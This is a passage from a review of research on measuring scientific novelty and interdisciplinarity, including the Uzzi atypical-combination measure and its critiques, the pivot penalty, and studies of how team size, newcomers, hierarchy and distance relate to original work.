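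Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* and applied it to 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science. They concluded that the most cited papers rest mainly on familiar combinations of earlier work and add a few unusual ones.

### Scoring a pair of journals

Uzzi and his co-authors used each journal to represent an area of knowledge. They listed every pair of references in a paper, replaced each reference with the journal that published it, and counted how often each pair of journals appeared in papers published in the same year. The database had 15,613 journals, which gives about 122 million possible pairs.

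Two large journals will often appear together by accident, so the researchers also needed to know what chance would produce. They had a program swap citations between papers at random until the links carried no information about subject. The swaps preserved how many references and citations each paper had and the years they came from. After repeating this to make several random networks, they gave each pair of journals a z-score:

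z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The expected count is the average across the random networks, and the standard deviation measures how much the count varied among them. If two journals appear together 300 times, and the random networks average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair scores 5. If they appear together only 50 times, the pair scores −7.5. Pairs above zero are conventional and pairs below zero are atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

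A z-score measures how surprising a journal pair's count is, and it depends heavily on the size of the journals. Two large journals expected to appear together 10,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 100, score 10 if they appear together 11,000 times, only 10% more than expected. Two small journals expected to appear together 4 times, with a standard deviation of 2, score just 8 if they appear together 20 times, five times the expected number. The small pair also cannot score below −2, because it cannot appear fewer than zero times. Pairs of large journals therefore tend to have the most extreme scores, both high and low.

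### A conventional base with a few unusual pairs

Uzzi and his co-authors summarised each paper's many pairs with two numbers. The paper's conventionality is the median of its z-scores. Its tail novelty depends on the 10th percentile, the score that only the most unusual tenth of its pairs fall below. Tail novelty is high if that score is below zero.

A paper from the 1980s that cites five articles in five different journals has ten journal pairs. If their scores are −12, −5, 20, 35, 70, 80, 95, 110, 130 and 160, the median is 75, slightly above that of the typical paper in that decade, and the 10th percentile is negative. The paper is therefore conventional at its median and novel in its tail.

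Most papers are very conventional on this measure. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. About 41% had high tail novelty.

Uzzi and his co-authors then split papers from 1990 to 2000 into four groups and counted the hits in each (the top 5% by citations, here over eight years).

| Conventionality (upper or lower half of medians) | Tail novelty | Hits per 100 papers |
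|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.11 |
| High | Low | 5.82 |
| Low | High | 5.33 |
| Low | Low | 2.05 |

Papers that combined a strongly conventional base with a few unusual pairs of earlier work were hits nearly twice as often as the average paper. Papers with unusual pairs but a less conventional base were hits only about as often as average. The study therefore links high impact to the combination, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that novelty alone raises impact. Even in the group with less conventional bases, nearly all papers mainly cited pairs that are more common than chance.

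In these figures, the advantages of tail novelty and a conventional base add up, with no extra gain for papers that have both. Tail novelty goes with about 3.3 more hits per 100 papers whether or not the base is conventional, and a conventional base goes with about 3.8 more whether or not the tail is novel. Papers with both made up only 6.7% of the total, so they produced about one in eight hits. Conventional papers without unusual pairs made up 44% and produced about half of all hits.

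A finer analysis with eleven levels of conventionality gave similar results. Papers with tail novelty did better at every level. Impact peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality and fell above that range.

Uzzi and his co-authors suggest that readers absorb a new idea more easily in a familiar setting. Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry instead of the calculus he had just developed, and Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that a paper with a conventional base belongs to a busy area, where more people can cite it.

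### Why teams of eight and teams of twenty differ

Tail novelty appeared in 36.1% of papers with one author, 39.8% with two and 49.7% with three or more. Conventionality hardly varied with team size, so teams added unusual pairs while still relying on familiar ones. This fits the burden-of-knowledge theory of Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the study.

Larger teams' greater novelty explains little of why they get more citations. Their papers have high tail novelty about 13.6 percentage points more often than papers by solo authors. If high tail novelty raises a paper's chance of being a hit by 3.3 percentage points, this difference raises the teams' overall hit rate by less than half a point, compared with an average hit rate of 5%. Uzzi and his co-authors found that larger teams had more impact at almost every mix of conventionality and novelty.

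In their 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues calculated the same index but plotted each team size separately. Novelty rose with each added author up to eight, though by less each time, and then fell sharply. At 20 authors it was about a third of the level for solo authors, and it stayed low for larger teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that a combination of distant areas is more likely to be published when a few members know both areas themselves than when the knowledge is spread across many people.

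The two results are compatible. Uzzi and his co-authors pooled all papers with three or more authors, and few papers have more than ten. Nearly all of the pooled papers therefore fall in the range where the preprint also found an advantage over working alone, and the few with 20 or more authors could hardly affect the pooled figure.

The fall after eight authors may have more to do with fields than with team size. Very large teams are common in high-energy physics. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) measured how far physics papers draw on different subfields, and high-energy physics, nuclear physics and astrophysics scored lowest. Their version of the Uzzi measure ranked the subfields in almost the same order. A curve that pools all of science would then fall at large team sizes even if adding people to a given project changed nothing. The preprint describes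 no adjustment for field when it compares team sizes on this measure, although it adjusted for field when it examined disruption.

In a 2015 study of scientific teams that adapted the Uzzi measure, You-Na Lee, John Walsh and Jian Wang also found that novelty rises and then falls with team size. According to *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (2026), the relationship depended on how varied the members' fields and tasks were. This suggests that the range of knowledge in a team is more useful to measure than the number of people, which is only a rough guide to that range.

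### Combinations that nobody has made before

Rare is a weaker standard than new. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper in the database, going back to 1980, had cited together. They also gave more weight to pairs that were harder to make. Two journals count as close if other papers tend to cite them alongside the same third journals, and as distant if they share few such partners. A paper's novelty is

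novelty = sum over its new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

where similarity runs from 0 for journals with no partners in common to 1 for journals with the same pattern of partners.

One of their examples is a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Doctors had used it without knowing how it worked. Peter Klein and his colleagues showed that it blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off, a finding that led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The paper's novelty score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field.

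Wang and his co-authors scored 661,643 papers from 2001 for novelty. About 89% made no new pair, and more than half of the rest made only one. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and followed its citations for 15 years. The table compares highly novel papers with papers that made no new pair, controlling for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

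| Outcome after 15 years | Difference in odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Among the least cited 10% of the field (against the middle 80%) | 15% higher |
| Among the most cited 10% (against the middle 80%) | 18% higher |
| Among the most cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Among the most cited 1%, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| Among the most cited 1%, counting only citations from the paper's own field | no clear difference |

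Novel papers were therefore more likely to have either very high or very low impact. A 57% increase on a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a hit is large, but it still leaves the chance below two in a hundred. The extra success came from other fields, as researchers in a paper's own field did not reward its novelty even after 15 years.

Unusual papers were recognized late, as disruptive papers are. When Wang and his co-authors counted citations for less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations, but from the fourth year they were more likely to be. Papers with a smaller degree of novelty pulled ahead only after nine years or more. Uzzi and his co-authors counted eight years of citations, so they may have understated how well unusual papers eventually do. Novel papers also appeared in less prestigious journals. The journal impact factor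 (the average citation rate of a journal's recent articles) was about 17% lower for highly novel papers than for comparable papers.

One of the rules that Wang and his co-authors used could exaggerate these gains. To exclude accidental pairings, they counted a new pair only if another paper repeated it within three years. This removed some failures from the novel group, because a combination that no one reused in that time did not count as novel. They tested their main results against changes in such rules, but a measure of novelty at the time of publication should not depend on what happens afterwards.

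### Whether journal pairs measure novelty

Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans objected in 2014 that fields and individual journals influence the Uzzi results, as Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Co-citations in context*. Using a different database, Boyack and Klavans also found that highly cited papers more often mixed conventional and unusual pairs. But papers with this mix had the highest hit rate in only 64.4% of the 243 fields that Uzzi and his co-authors had examined, so the original description of the pattern as "nearly universal" is too strong. Three multidisciplinary journals supplied 9.4% of all atypical pairs. Papers in these journals can be about almost any subject, so a pair that includes one of the journals may not combine ideas in an unusual way.

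Bradley and his co-authors traced part of the problem to the random networks. The swapping program could replace a physics reference with one from entomology or classical literature as easily as with another from physics. In practice, about 80% of the references in physical science papers are to other physical science papers, although the physical sciences supply only 35% of all references. One round of swapping raised the number of genetics references in a set of applied physics papers from 1 to 1,496.

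Random papers draw their references from every field, so they rarely cite two physics journals together, and a real physics paper that does so looks extremely conventional. Much of a paper's conventionality score may therefore reflect only that it stayed within its field. Bradley and his co-authors fixed this by swapping references only within a field, in three sets of papers from 1985, 1995 and 2005. Their model matched real citations better, and the general pattern disappeared. In immunology and metabolism, highly cited papers tended to be conventional but not novel. In applied physics they tended to be novel but not conventional. Three fields are too few to generalize to the rest of science, and the best-performing category also changed with the cut-offs used to define hits and novelty. Still, this is the most serious objection to the claim that the same mix of conventionality and novelty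 goes with high impact in every field.

Fontana and her co-authors asked whether the Uzzi measure captures novelty or only interdisciplinarity. They used 230,854 physics articles and replaced journals with the detailed subject codes that physicists assign to their papers. The Uzzi measure had a correlation of 91.2% with disparity, a standard measure of how far apart a paper's cited fields are. For both measures, citation impact rose with distance up to a point and then fell.

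I find it hard to avoid the conclusion that the Uzzi measure mostly records distance between fields.

The hit rates would still be correct, but they would mean something like "highly cited papers stay mainly in one field and borrow a little from a distant one". Uzzi and his co-authors had noticed that pairing journals from different disciplines is not the same as pairing them atypically, since only 40.1% of journal pairs that crossed disciplines in the 1990s were atypical. Fontana and her co-authors give a reason to expect any measure of this kind to miss some novelty. Two papers can combine the same sources and reach very different results, just as diamond and graphite are different arrangements of the same carbon atoms.

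Their results were worse for the measure based on first-ever combinations. They shuffled the references in their physics data and recalculated the scores. Real papers made new combinations 12% of the time and shuffled ones 21%, but the overall distributions of scores were very similar, and the shuffled scores predicted citations about as well as the real ones did. This suggests that some of the measure's link with impact comes from the structure of the citation network rather than from what authors chose to combine.

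Neither measure picked out celebrated work. Of 61 physics papers that had won Nobel Prizes or that editors had chosen as milestones, 16 were in the top fifth on the Uzzi measure, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and none was in the top 1%. On the first-ever measure, 44 of the 61 scored zero. The two papers behind the 2007 Nobel Prize, for an effect that made much denser hard disks possible, did not stand out on either measure. The sample is small, and a prize can reward a discovery made with familiar tools. Wang and his co-authors say that breakthroughs can also come from a new instrument or an unexpected observation.

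### Citations as the yardstick

All of these studies judge success largely by citations. *Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2025) points to a survey of 9,000 academics in 15 fields, who said that more than half of the papers they cited had influenced them only slightly. Researchers also often use an idea without citing its source. Arts and his co-authors found that only a small minority of the papers that reused a new scientific term cited the paper that introduced it.

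Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, compared the Uzzi scores with the disruption index. Atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to be disruptive. Disruption was most likely when a paper's typical pair, and not only its most unusual ones, was rarer than expected by chance, whereas mixed papers did best on citations. Atypical papers had fewer citations while their disruption scores were still settling. All the doubts about the disruption index also apply to these results.

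Some kinds of novelty may also attract more citations than others. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to sort 15,322 articles from *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Articles with only new results received more citations than articles that were new in all three respects. Those two groups made up 98.37% of the sample, so the study provides almost no evidence about other combinations, and the model misclassified some articles.

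### Looking for new ideas in the text

Some researchers search the text of papers, instead of their reference lists, for words and concepts that are new to science. Arts and his co-authors searched the titles and abstracts of 75.3 million papers published between 1901 and 2023, and recorded the first paper to use each word, noun phrase and combination of words or phrases. "Transistor", for example, first appears in a 1948 paper that later won its authors a share of a Nobel Prize, and 128,821 papers have used the word since. About 7% of papers introduced a new word and 25% a new phrase.

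To test these counts, they matched 584 Nobel-winning papers with ordinary papers from the same journal, year and subfield. The number of new phrases distinguished the two groups better than any other measure available at publication. In regressions that also allowed for text length and number of references, neither the Uzzi measure nor the first-ever measure distinguished the groups, and adding these two to the text measures did not improve the predictions. One of the researchers, Reinhilde Veugelers, had helped to develop the first-ever measure, so they were not promoting their own method over a rival's. Papers with more new language were also more likely to become highly cited, and text measures generally predicted this better than the two citation-based ones.

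Counting new terms can overstate novelty, because authors can coin a name for an old idea. *Unveiling Novelty Evolution in the field of Library and Information Science* (2026) warns that new terminology may be only superficial innovation. The method also missed the papers behind the 2004 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, on how cells mark proteins for destruction. Like Wang and his co-authors, Arts and his colleagues used some hindsight, because they dropped any term that appears only once in the whole record.

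More recent methods try to capture meaning as well as vocabulary. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) argues that journals are too coarse to stand for pieces of knowledge and measures distances between smaller units. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) uses a language model to represent the full text of each paper, with separate scores for its theory, its method, and its main question and answer. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026) still uses the older approach, taking ready-made Uzzi scores from SciSciNet.

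*A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) reports that peer review is the only method of measuring novelty that is generally accepted across fields. But peer review can be biased against novelty. Wang and his co-authors describe a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to research proposals that combined topics in new ways.

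The relationship between team size and novelty seems to depend on how novelty is measured. Unusual journal pairs are most common in papers by teams of about eight, while Lin and Wu's 2023 study found that new concepts came slightly more often from small teams, though it did not adjust for year. Arts and his co-authors have published their scores for all 75.3 million papers, so anyone could compare small and large teams within the same year and field.

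## Interdisciplinary work, newcomers and hierarchy in teams

Interdisciplinary research combines knowledge from two or more disciplines. The Uzzi measure of unusual journal pairs mostly captures one part of this, the distance between the fields a paper cites. Researchers who study interdisciplinarity directly find that it often brings a paper more citations but takes its authors more time and makes them less likely to win grants. Researchers who study team composition report more original work from newcomers, from teams with little hierarchy and from people who work in the same place, though much of this evidence depends on the disputed disruption index.

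### Variety, balance and disparity

Most measures start from a paper's reference list. The Web of Science sorts journals into about 250 subject categories, so a program can look up the categories of the journals a paper cites. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, separate three properties of such a list:

- Variety is the number of categories the paper cites.
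- Balance is how evenly its references are spread across them.
- Disparity is how far apart the categories are on average, judged by how differently papers in each category cite.

The Rao-Stirling index combines all three:

RS = sum over all pairs of categories i and j of (pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ)

Here p is the share of references in a category, and d is the distance between two categories, from 0 to 1. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. The distances in these examples are invented.

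| Ten references | Distance between the fields | RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in civil engineering, 5 in chemical engineering | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 9 in geography, 1 in optics | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 5 in geography, 5 in optics | 0.9 | 0.45 |

A paper that draws evenly on two neighbouring fields gets almost the same interdisciplinarity score as a geography paper with one reference to optics, although few people would call them the same kind of work.

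Measures of interdisciplinarity often disagree. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, applied 16 of them to 224 Web of Science categories, using articles from 2010. Nanoscience, which many people regard as a model interdisciplinary field, ranked anywhere from 3rd to 209th, depending on the measure. Mathematics ranked 221st when they calculated a Rao-Stirling score for each paper and averaged the scores, but 79th when they pooled all the field's references and scored the pool. The two versions correlated at 0.91 across all fields, so even closely correlated measures can rank a single field very differently.

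The choice of distance measure matters even more. Researchers can treat two fields as close if they cite the same other fields, or if they often cite each other. Wang and Schneider calculated the paper-level index both ways, and the two sets of field scores had a correlation of only 0.18. Under the second definition, nearly all pairs of fields are almost as far apart as possible, so distance hardly affects the result.

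Wang and Schneider also doubt that diverse references are enough to show integration. A paper can cite five fields in its introduction without integrating anything from them, and the most widely used measures do not separate such papers from those that do integrate the fields they cite.

### Whether distant combinations get more citations

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of interdisciplinarity and citations. Some found a positive relationship, one found none, one found a negative relationship in some disciplines, and others found that moderately interdisciplinary papers were cited most. Two large studies from 2015 also have conflicting results.

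Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, examined 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012. They placed 554 subdisciplines on a map of science and looked at pairs of subdisciplines that papers cited together. They compared the citations those papers received with the average for the same subdiscipline and year. Papers citing the nearest pairs received 1.26 times the average, and papers citing the farthest pairs received 1.72 times. For 69.9% of pairs, the papers were cited more than expected in both subdisciplines, and for 3.3% they were cited more than expected in neither.

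The advantage of distance is less steady than those averages suggest. The median rises from 1.20 for the nearest pairs to about 1.5, then levels off over the farthest four of the ten distance groups. Larivière and colleagues attribute the further rise in the average to a few very highly cited pairs. Their study counts pairs of subdisciplines, so a paper with a long and varied reference list contributes to many pairs, while a paper that cites only one subdiscipline contributes to none. Papers with long reference lists tend to be cited more, and the study did not control for the length of the list.

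Yegros-Yegros and colleagues studied 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and one branch of physics. They counted five years of citations and controlled for factors such as the number of authors and institutions. The Rao-Stirling index had no clear relationship with citations. Citations rose with one of its components, variety, and fell with the other two, balance and disparity, so combining them in one index could hide these relationships.

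They also report that each component has an inverted-U relationship with citations, which people often summarise by saying that moderate interdisciplinarity is best. Based on their regression coefficients, each curve peaks far from the typical paper.

| Component | Median paper | Where predicted citations peak |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 8 categories | about 18 categories |
| Balance (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.44 |
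| Disparity (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Most papers are below the peak for variety and could cite more fields, while most are already well past the peaks for balance and disparity. The best-cited papers in these four fields had a clear home discipline and took a few references from each of many nearby ones. This resembles the pattern Uzzi et al. described, a familiar base with a few unusual additions.

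The two studies contradict each other on distance, perhaps partly because they counted citations over different periods. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, counted citations for 13 years and compared papers within the same journal. Like Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, they found that citations rise with variety and fall with balance, but in their data citations also rise with disparity, at a decreasing rate. If papers that join distant fields take longer to be noticed, as highly novel papers do, a five-year count would miss much of their success.

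### More citations, fewer papers

The clearest evidence that interdisciplinary work involves a trade-off for individual scientists comes from *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of a study published in 2017. The study used a version of the Rao-Stirling index to score the interdisciplinarity of about 32,000 articles by 854 scientists at 52 American research centres that work with industry. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) reports that, in the published results, a rise of 0.10 in a scientist's average score was associated with 6.2% more citations and 9.6% fewer papers over a career. The average article in the sample scored 0.62, and the average article in *Nature* scored 0.71.

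In the draft, a scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity published 24 papers and had 297 citations, while one at the 20th percentile published 26 and had 253. Scientists also published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the gap in output does not just reflect differences between scientists.

Interdisciplinary work was also riskier. Among 647 scientists who had written both more and less interdisciplinary papers, the more interdisciplinary ones included more highly cited papers and more papers with few citations. The standard deviation of citations averaged 30.4 for the more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the less interdisciplinary ones.

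Distance between fields seems to cause the loss of output. When Leahey and colleagues replaced their index with a plain count of the fields a scientist cited, the loss disappeared, and scientists who cited more fields published more. Scientists who wrote some papers in one field and some in another were also no less productive. Those who published less were the ones who combined distant fields within the same paper.

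The trade-off between citations and output varies by field. Interdisciplinary papers gained more citations in the life sciences, where such work is common, than in electrical engineering. The loss of output was smaller in fields that were becoming more interdisciplinary.

### The penalty for changing direction

A scientist can also cross a boundary by moving to a new topic. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covered millions of papers and patents and measured how far each new work departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals cited in each. Impact fell steeply as the distance grew. Among papers from 2020, 7.4% of those closest to the author's past work became highly cited, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

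People who change topic may differ from people who stay, so Hill and his co-authors also looked at events that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into one. Among scientists who turned to COVID-19 research in 2020, the penalty was larger for those who had moved further from their earlier work. This makes it harder to attribute the result to weaker scientists changing topic more often.

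In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee thought an earlier version of the paper neglected the possible benefits of pivoting. The referee also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The timing point is serious because unusual work gains recognition slowly.

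*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared researchers with themselves at different times and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with 25.7% more citations per paper. This citation advantage shrank as researchers gained experience but never became a disadvantage.

In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) looked for the penalty for changing fields at the start of a career, before researchers have established reputations. They used all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. They measured the distance between the two subjects using the text of published abstracts.

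With grades, test scores and demographic characteristics held constant, the average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points from a baseline of 15.0%, the same effect as a drop of about 0.06 in grade point average. Having a recommender who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this decrease, although that result was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of distance.

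Students who had changed subject also graduated more slowly. At any given time, they were 10.7% less likely to finish than comparable students who had not. They published as much and were cited as often as the others, and they were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort on either measure. Changing fields at this stage therefore seems to delay graduation without raising the chance of a large success that might justify the risk.

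### Costs of the work and costs of the reward system

Some of these penalties come from how science rewards people. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, for example, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council between 2010 and 2014. According to Nature Asia, they scored each proposal on the number of fields it covered, their proportions and how different they were. Proposals with higher scores won funding less often, whatever their year, main field or number of fields.

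Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that reviewers trained in one discipline may not know how to judge a plan for integrating several. That is plausible, but the proposals could also have been weaker, and we can't tell from funding records which explanation is right. Changing how panels work would address the reviewers' difficulty but would not make weak proposals stronger.

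Interdisciplinary research is also harder to do, because someone has to learn the second field and people from different fields have to understand each other. Leahey and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost output and found more signs of trouble in doing the research than in publishing it. Among 711 articles in two journals, time under review had no clear relationship with how interdisciplinary an article was. Unpublished manuscripts that later reached a journal were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that did not. The manuscripts came from only 63 scientists, but they are better evidence than the review times, which cover only accepted papers.

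Two further results suggest that the loss of output comes from difficulty coordinating. Working repeatedly with the same people reduced the loss. Authors surveyed about 68 papers described communication as less clear and more difficult for the more interdisciplinary ones, although these differences were only marginally significant.

Learning a second discipline takes time even for people who work alone. Leahey and a colleague interviewed 18 humanities scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline after getting tenure. Of these, 89% mentioned extra mental effort and 78% mentioned extra time. A philosopher who was studying law said that "there isn't enough time in the day to read it all".

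The PhD study shows both kinds of disadvantage in the same people. Committees admitted fewer applicants who were changing subject, which is a disadvantage created by the reward system. The few who got in took longer to graduate than their classmates, which suggests that catching up in a new subject is a real burden. If prejudice were the only reason for the lower admissions, they should have done better, because they had met a higher standard. They published as well as anyone else, though, so the committees may still have been too cautious.

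Yegros-Yegros and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. Combinations of distant ideas may be less likely to work, or readers may be reluctant to cite papers that mix very different bodies of knowledge.

Only some of these drawbacks could apply to an AI system. A model trained on the literature of every field has done most of the learning, and it has no career to protect. Ideas that do not fit together would still fail, and human reviewers could still reject its interdisciplinary proposals as long as humans decide what to fund and publish.

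### Visitors from distant fields

A team from a single discipline can still combine several. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines*, Shi and Evans (2023) trained a model on tens of millions of papers and patents to predict which subjects will appear together in a paper and which journals it will cite. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave it a very low probability, and surprising papers were more likely to be in the top 10% by citations.

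Shi and Evans then found that the surprising papers came most often from scientists in one area who published a solution to a problem for readers in a distant area, rather than from researchers with broad careers or teams with members from many fields. The result does not use the disruption index, but it does rely on citations to measure success.

This finding and the pivot penalty can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. Hill and his co-authors compare a paper with its author's earlier work, while Shi and Evans compare it with the rest of the literature. A chemist who takes up a crowded topic in neuroscience and uses its standard methods has moved far from their earlier work without producing a surprising paper. A chemist who solves a neuroscience problem with a technique from chemistry has moved far and produced a surprising one. The penalty can therefore fall on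 most visitors to a distant field while a few of them produce an unusually large share of the breakthroughs.

Shi and Evans also started from published papers, so they would not see visitors who failed to solve anything. Their result shows where surprising successes tend to come from, but not how often a visit succeeds. The PhD students who changed subject had no more top papers than others, but they had come to learn the new field's methods, so they were more like immigrants than visitors.

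If the result is right, it weakens the case for putting every kind of expertise in one team. A field could get much of the benefit from separate groups with different backgrounds, as long as they sometimes work on each other's problems.

### New collaborators and beginners

Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, call a team fresher when fewer of its members have published together before. Fresher teams wrote papers that scored higher on originality and influenced a wider range of fields, and these differences were larger in big teams. Members new to the whole group mattered more than new links between existing members.

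The originality result rests on the disruption index, so any flaw in how the index treats reference lists affects this result too. The finding about a wider range of fields does not depend on the index. Leahey and colleagues found that people who keep working together lose less output when they combine distant fields. The two findings are compatible, because people who keep working together may also stop surprising one another.

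*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) analysed 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 in SciSciNet, defining a beginner as an author with no earlier publication. Papers by teams with more beginners tended to rank higher on the disruption index, with a correlation of 0.11. The correlation between disruption rank and the share of senior authors (11 or more years since their first paper) was −0.08. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines, in every decade and at each team size. Disruption usually falls as teams grow, but the fall was weaker when beginners made up most of the team.

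A correlation of 0.11 means that the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption rank. Kamal and Baten report that 24 of the 50 most disruptive team compositions had at least as many beginners as members from any other career stage. That is hard to interpret without knowing how common this was among the other compositions.

Some evidence on teams with more beginners comes from outside the disruption index. These teams cited more unusual combinations of journals, as measured by a version of the Uzzi measure, and they cited less popular, though not older, work. This is useful support, but citing less popular work also raises a disruption score almost automatically, as it does for small teams.

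Errors in the database could produce part of the pattern. If a program fails to link an author's papers, an experienced author can look like a beginner. Poor records are also more likely to lack references, and missing references raise disruption scores. Short letters by people who publish only once would have a similar effect. A test limited to authors with verified publication histories and papers with complete reference lists would show how much of the pattern remains.

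Papers by teams with more beginners received fewer citations on average, and a higher disruption rank went with more citations only among the most disruptive papers. Papers by beginners were most disruptive when their coauthors were also early in their careers or had written disruptive papers before.

### Flat teams and distant teams

An author list does not show who made the decisions. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 reports in which authors stated what each had done. The tasks fell into two broad roles, leading (directing the research and presenting it) and supporting (collecting data, analysing it and discussing results). A team's flatness is the share of its members in leading roles, so a team of ten with two leaders scores 0.2 and one with five scores 0.5.

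Most papers do not state what each author contributed, so Xu, Wu and Evans trained a model to estimate the share of leaders in a team and applied it to 16.4 million other papers. Compared with flat teams, hierarchical teams produced work that was less novel and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers received more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. Hierarchy was also associated with more publications for people at the top and fewer for those below them. The same person did more disruptive work in a flat team than in a hierarchical team of the same size.

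The claim about developing existing ideas depends on the disruption index, but the results on novelty and long-term citations also support it. Two of the three authors, Wu and Evans, co-wrote the 2019 study of team size, so this study is not an independent check on that one. For nearly all the papers, the measure of hierarchy is an estimate. A project may also be hierarchical because its question is already settled, so hierarchy could be a result of developmental work instead of a cause, much as Galesic suggested for size.

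If the finding holds, team structure could explain part of the apparent effect of team size, because large teams usually have a smaller share of leaders. A large flat team might then avoid some of the caution that people attribute to large teams.

Distance between team members is also associated with less disruptive work. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, compared 20 million papers and 4 million patents by how far apart team members were. For papers, the chance of scoring above zero on the disruption index fell from 28% when the team worked in one city to 22% when members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%.

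Counting the papers that score above zero reduces the influence of reference-list length, but the main result still depends entirely on the disruption index. Authors' statements about who did what provide separate evidence for the explanation. People who worked in the same place more often conceived ideas and designed the research together, while those far apart tended to share later, technical tasks such as analysing data. This suggests that distant collaborators have difficulty sharing half-formed ideas, which are hard to convey in writing.

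### Whether collaboration structure explains the effect of size

Zheng and Hou (2025) make the boldest claim about team structure. In *Synergy, not size*, they analysed 14.3 million papers from 1960 to 2020 in 19 disciplines and concluded that "synergy" accounts for 75–85% of the relationship between team size and disruption. If that were correct, the debate about team size would mostly be about the wrong variable.

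Their synergy factor does not observe how people work together. It assumes that scientists settle on the team sizes that serve them best, so a common size must be a good one. For a team size g in a given discipline:

R(g) = z × p(g) × g

Here p(g) is the share of all authorships in the discipline that belong to papers with g authors, and z is a constant that scales the result. Suppose a discipline has 100 solo papers and 50 papers by pairs. Each group has 100 authorships, so p is 0.5 for both, z is 2, and R is 1 for solo authors and 2 for pairs. The calculation does not use the quality or content of the papers.

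On this measure, synergy peaks at 1.32 for solo authors in philosophy, at 9.1 for teams of about four in physics, and at about 8.6 for teams of five or six in medicine. These peaks match the usual team sizes in each discipline reasonably well.

Zheng and Hou's analysis cannot show that synergy matters more than size. They fit a smooth curve to R for each discipline and use its value at a paper's number of authors as that paper's synergy. Two papers in the same discipline with the same number of authors therefore always have the same synergy, however well or badly their authors worked together. The analysis explains the effect of size with a different function of size. It could detect that disruption does not change in a straight line as teams grow.

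The study also depends on the disruption index throughout. It uses the DI5 variant, which works poorly for papers with short reference lists, and counts only five years of citations, which is too few for many small teams' papers.

Zheng and Hou also report that papers with exceptional researchers among their authors have disruption scores 561% higher than others, but scores lie so close to zero that a large percentage difference can be very small in absolute terms. They also found that authors with many citations lowered a paper's disruption, while authors with a record of disruptive papers raised it. Similarly, Kamal and Baten found more disruption when beginners worked with people who had a record of disruptive papers. Some people may have a talent for opening new directions, but neither study rules out that they score high repeatedly because they work in niche areas with few famous papers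 to cite.

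## Whether findings about human teams apply to AI copies

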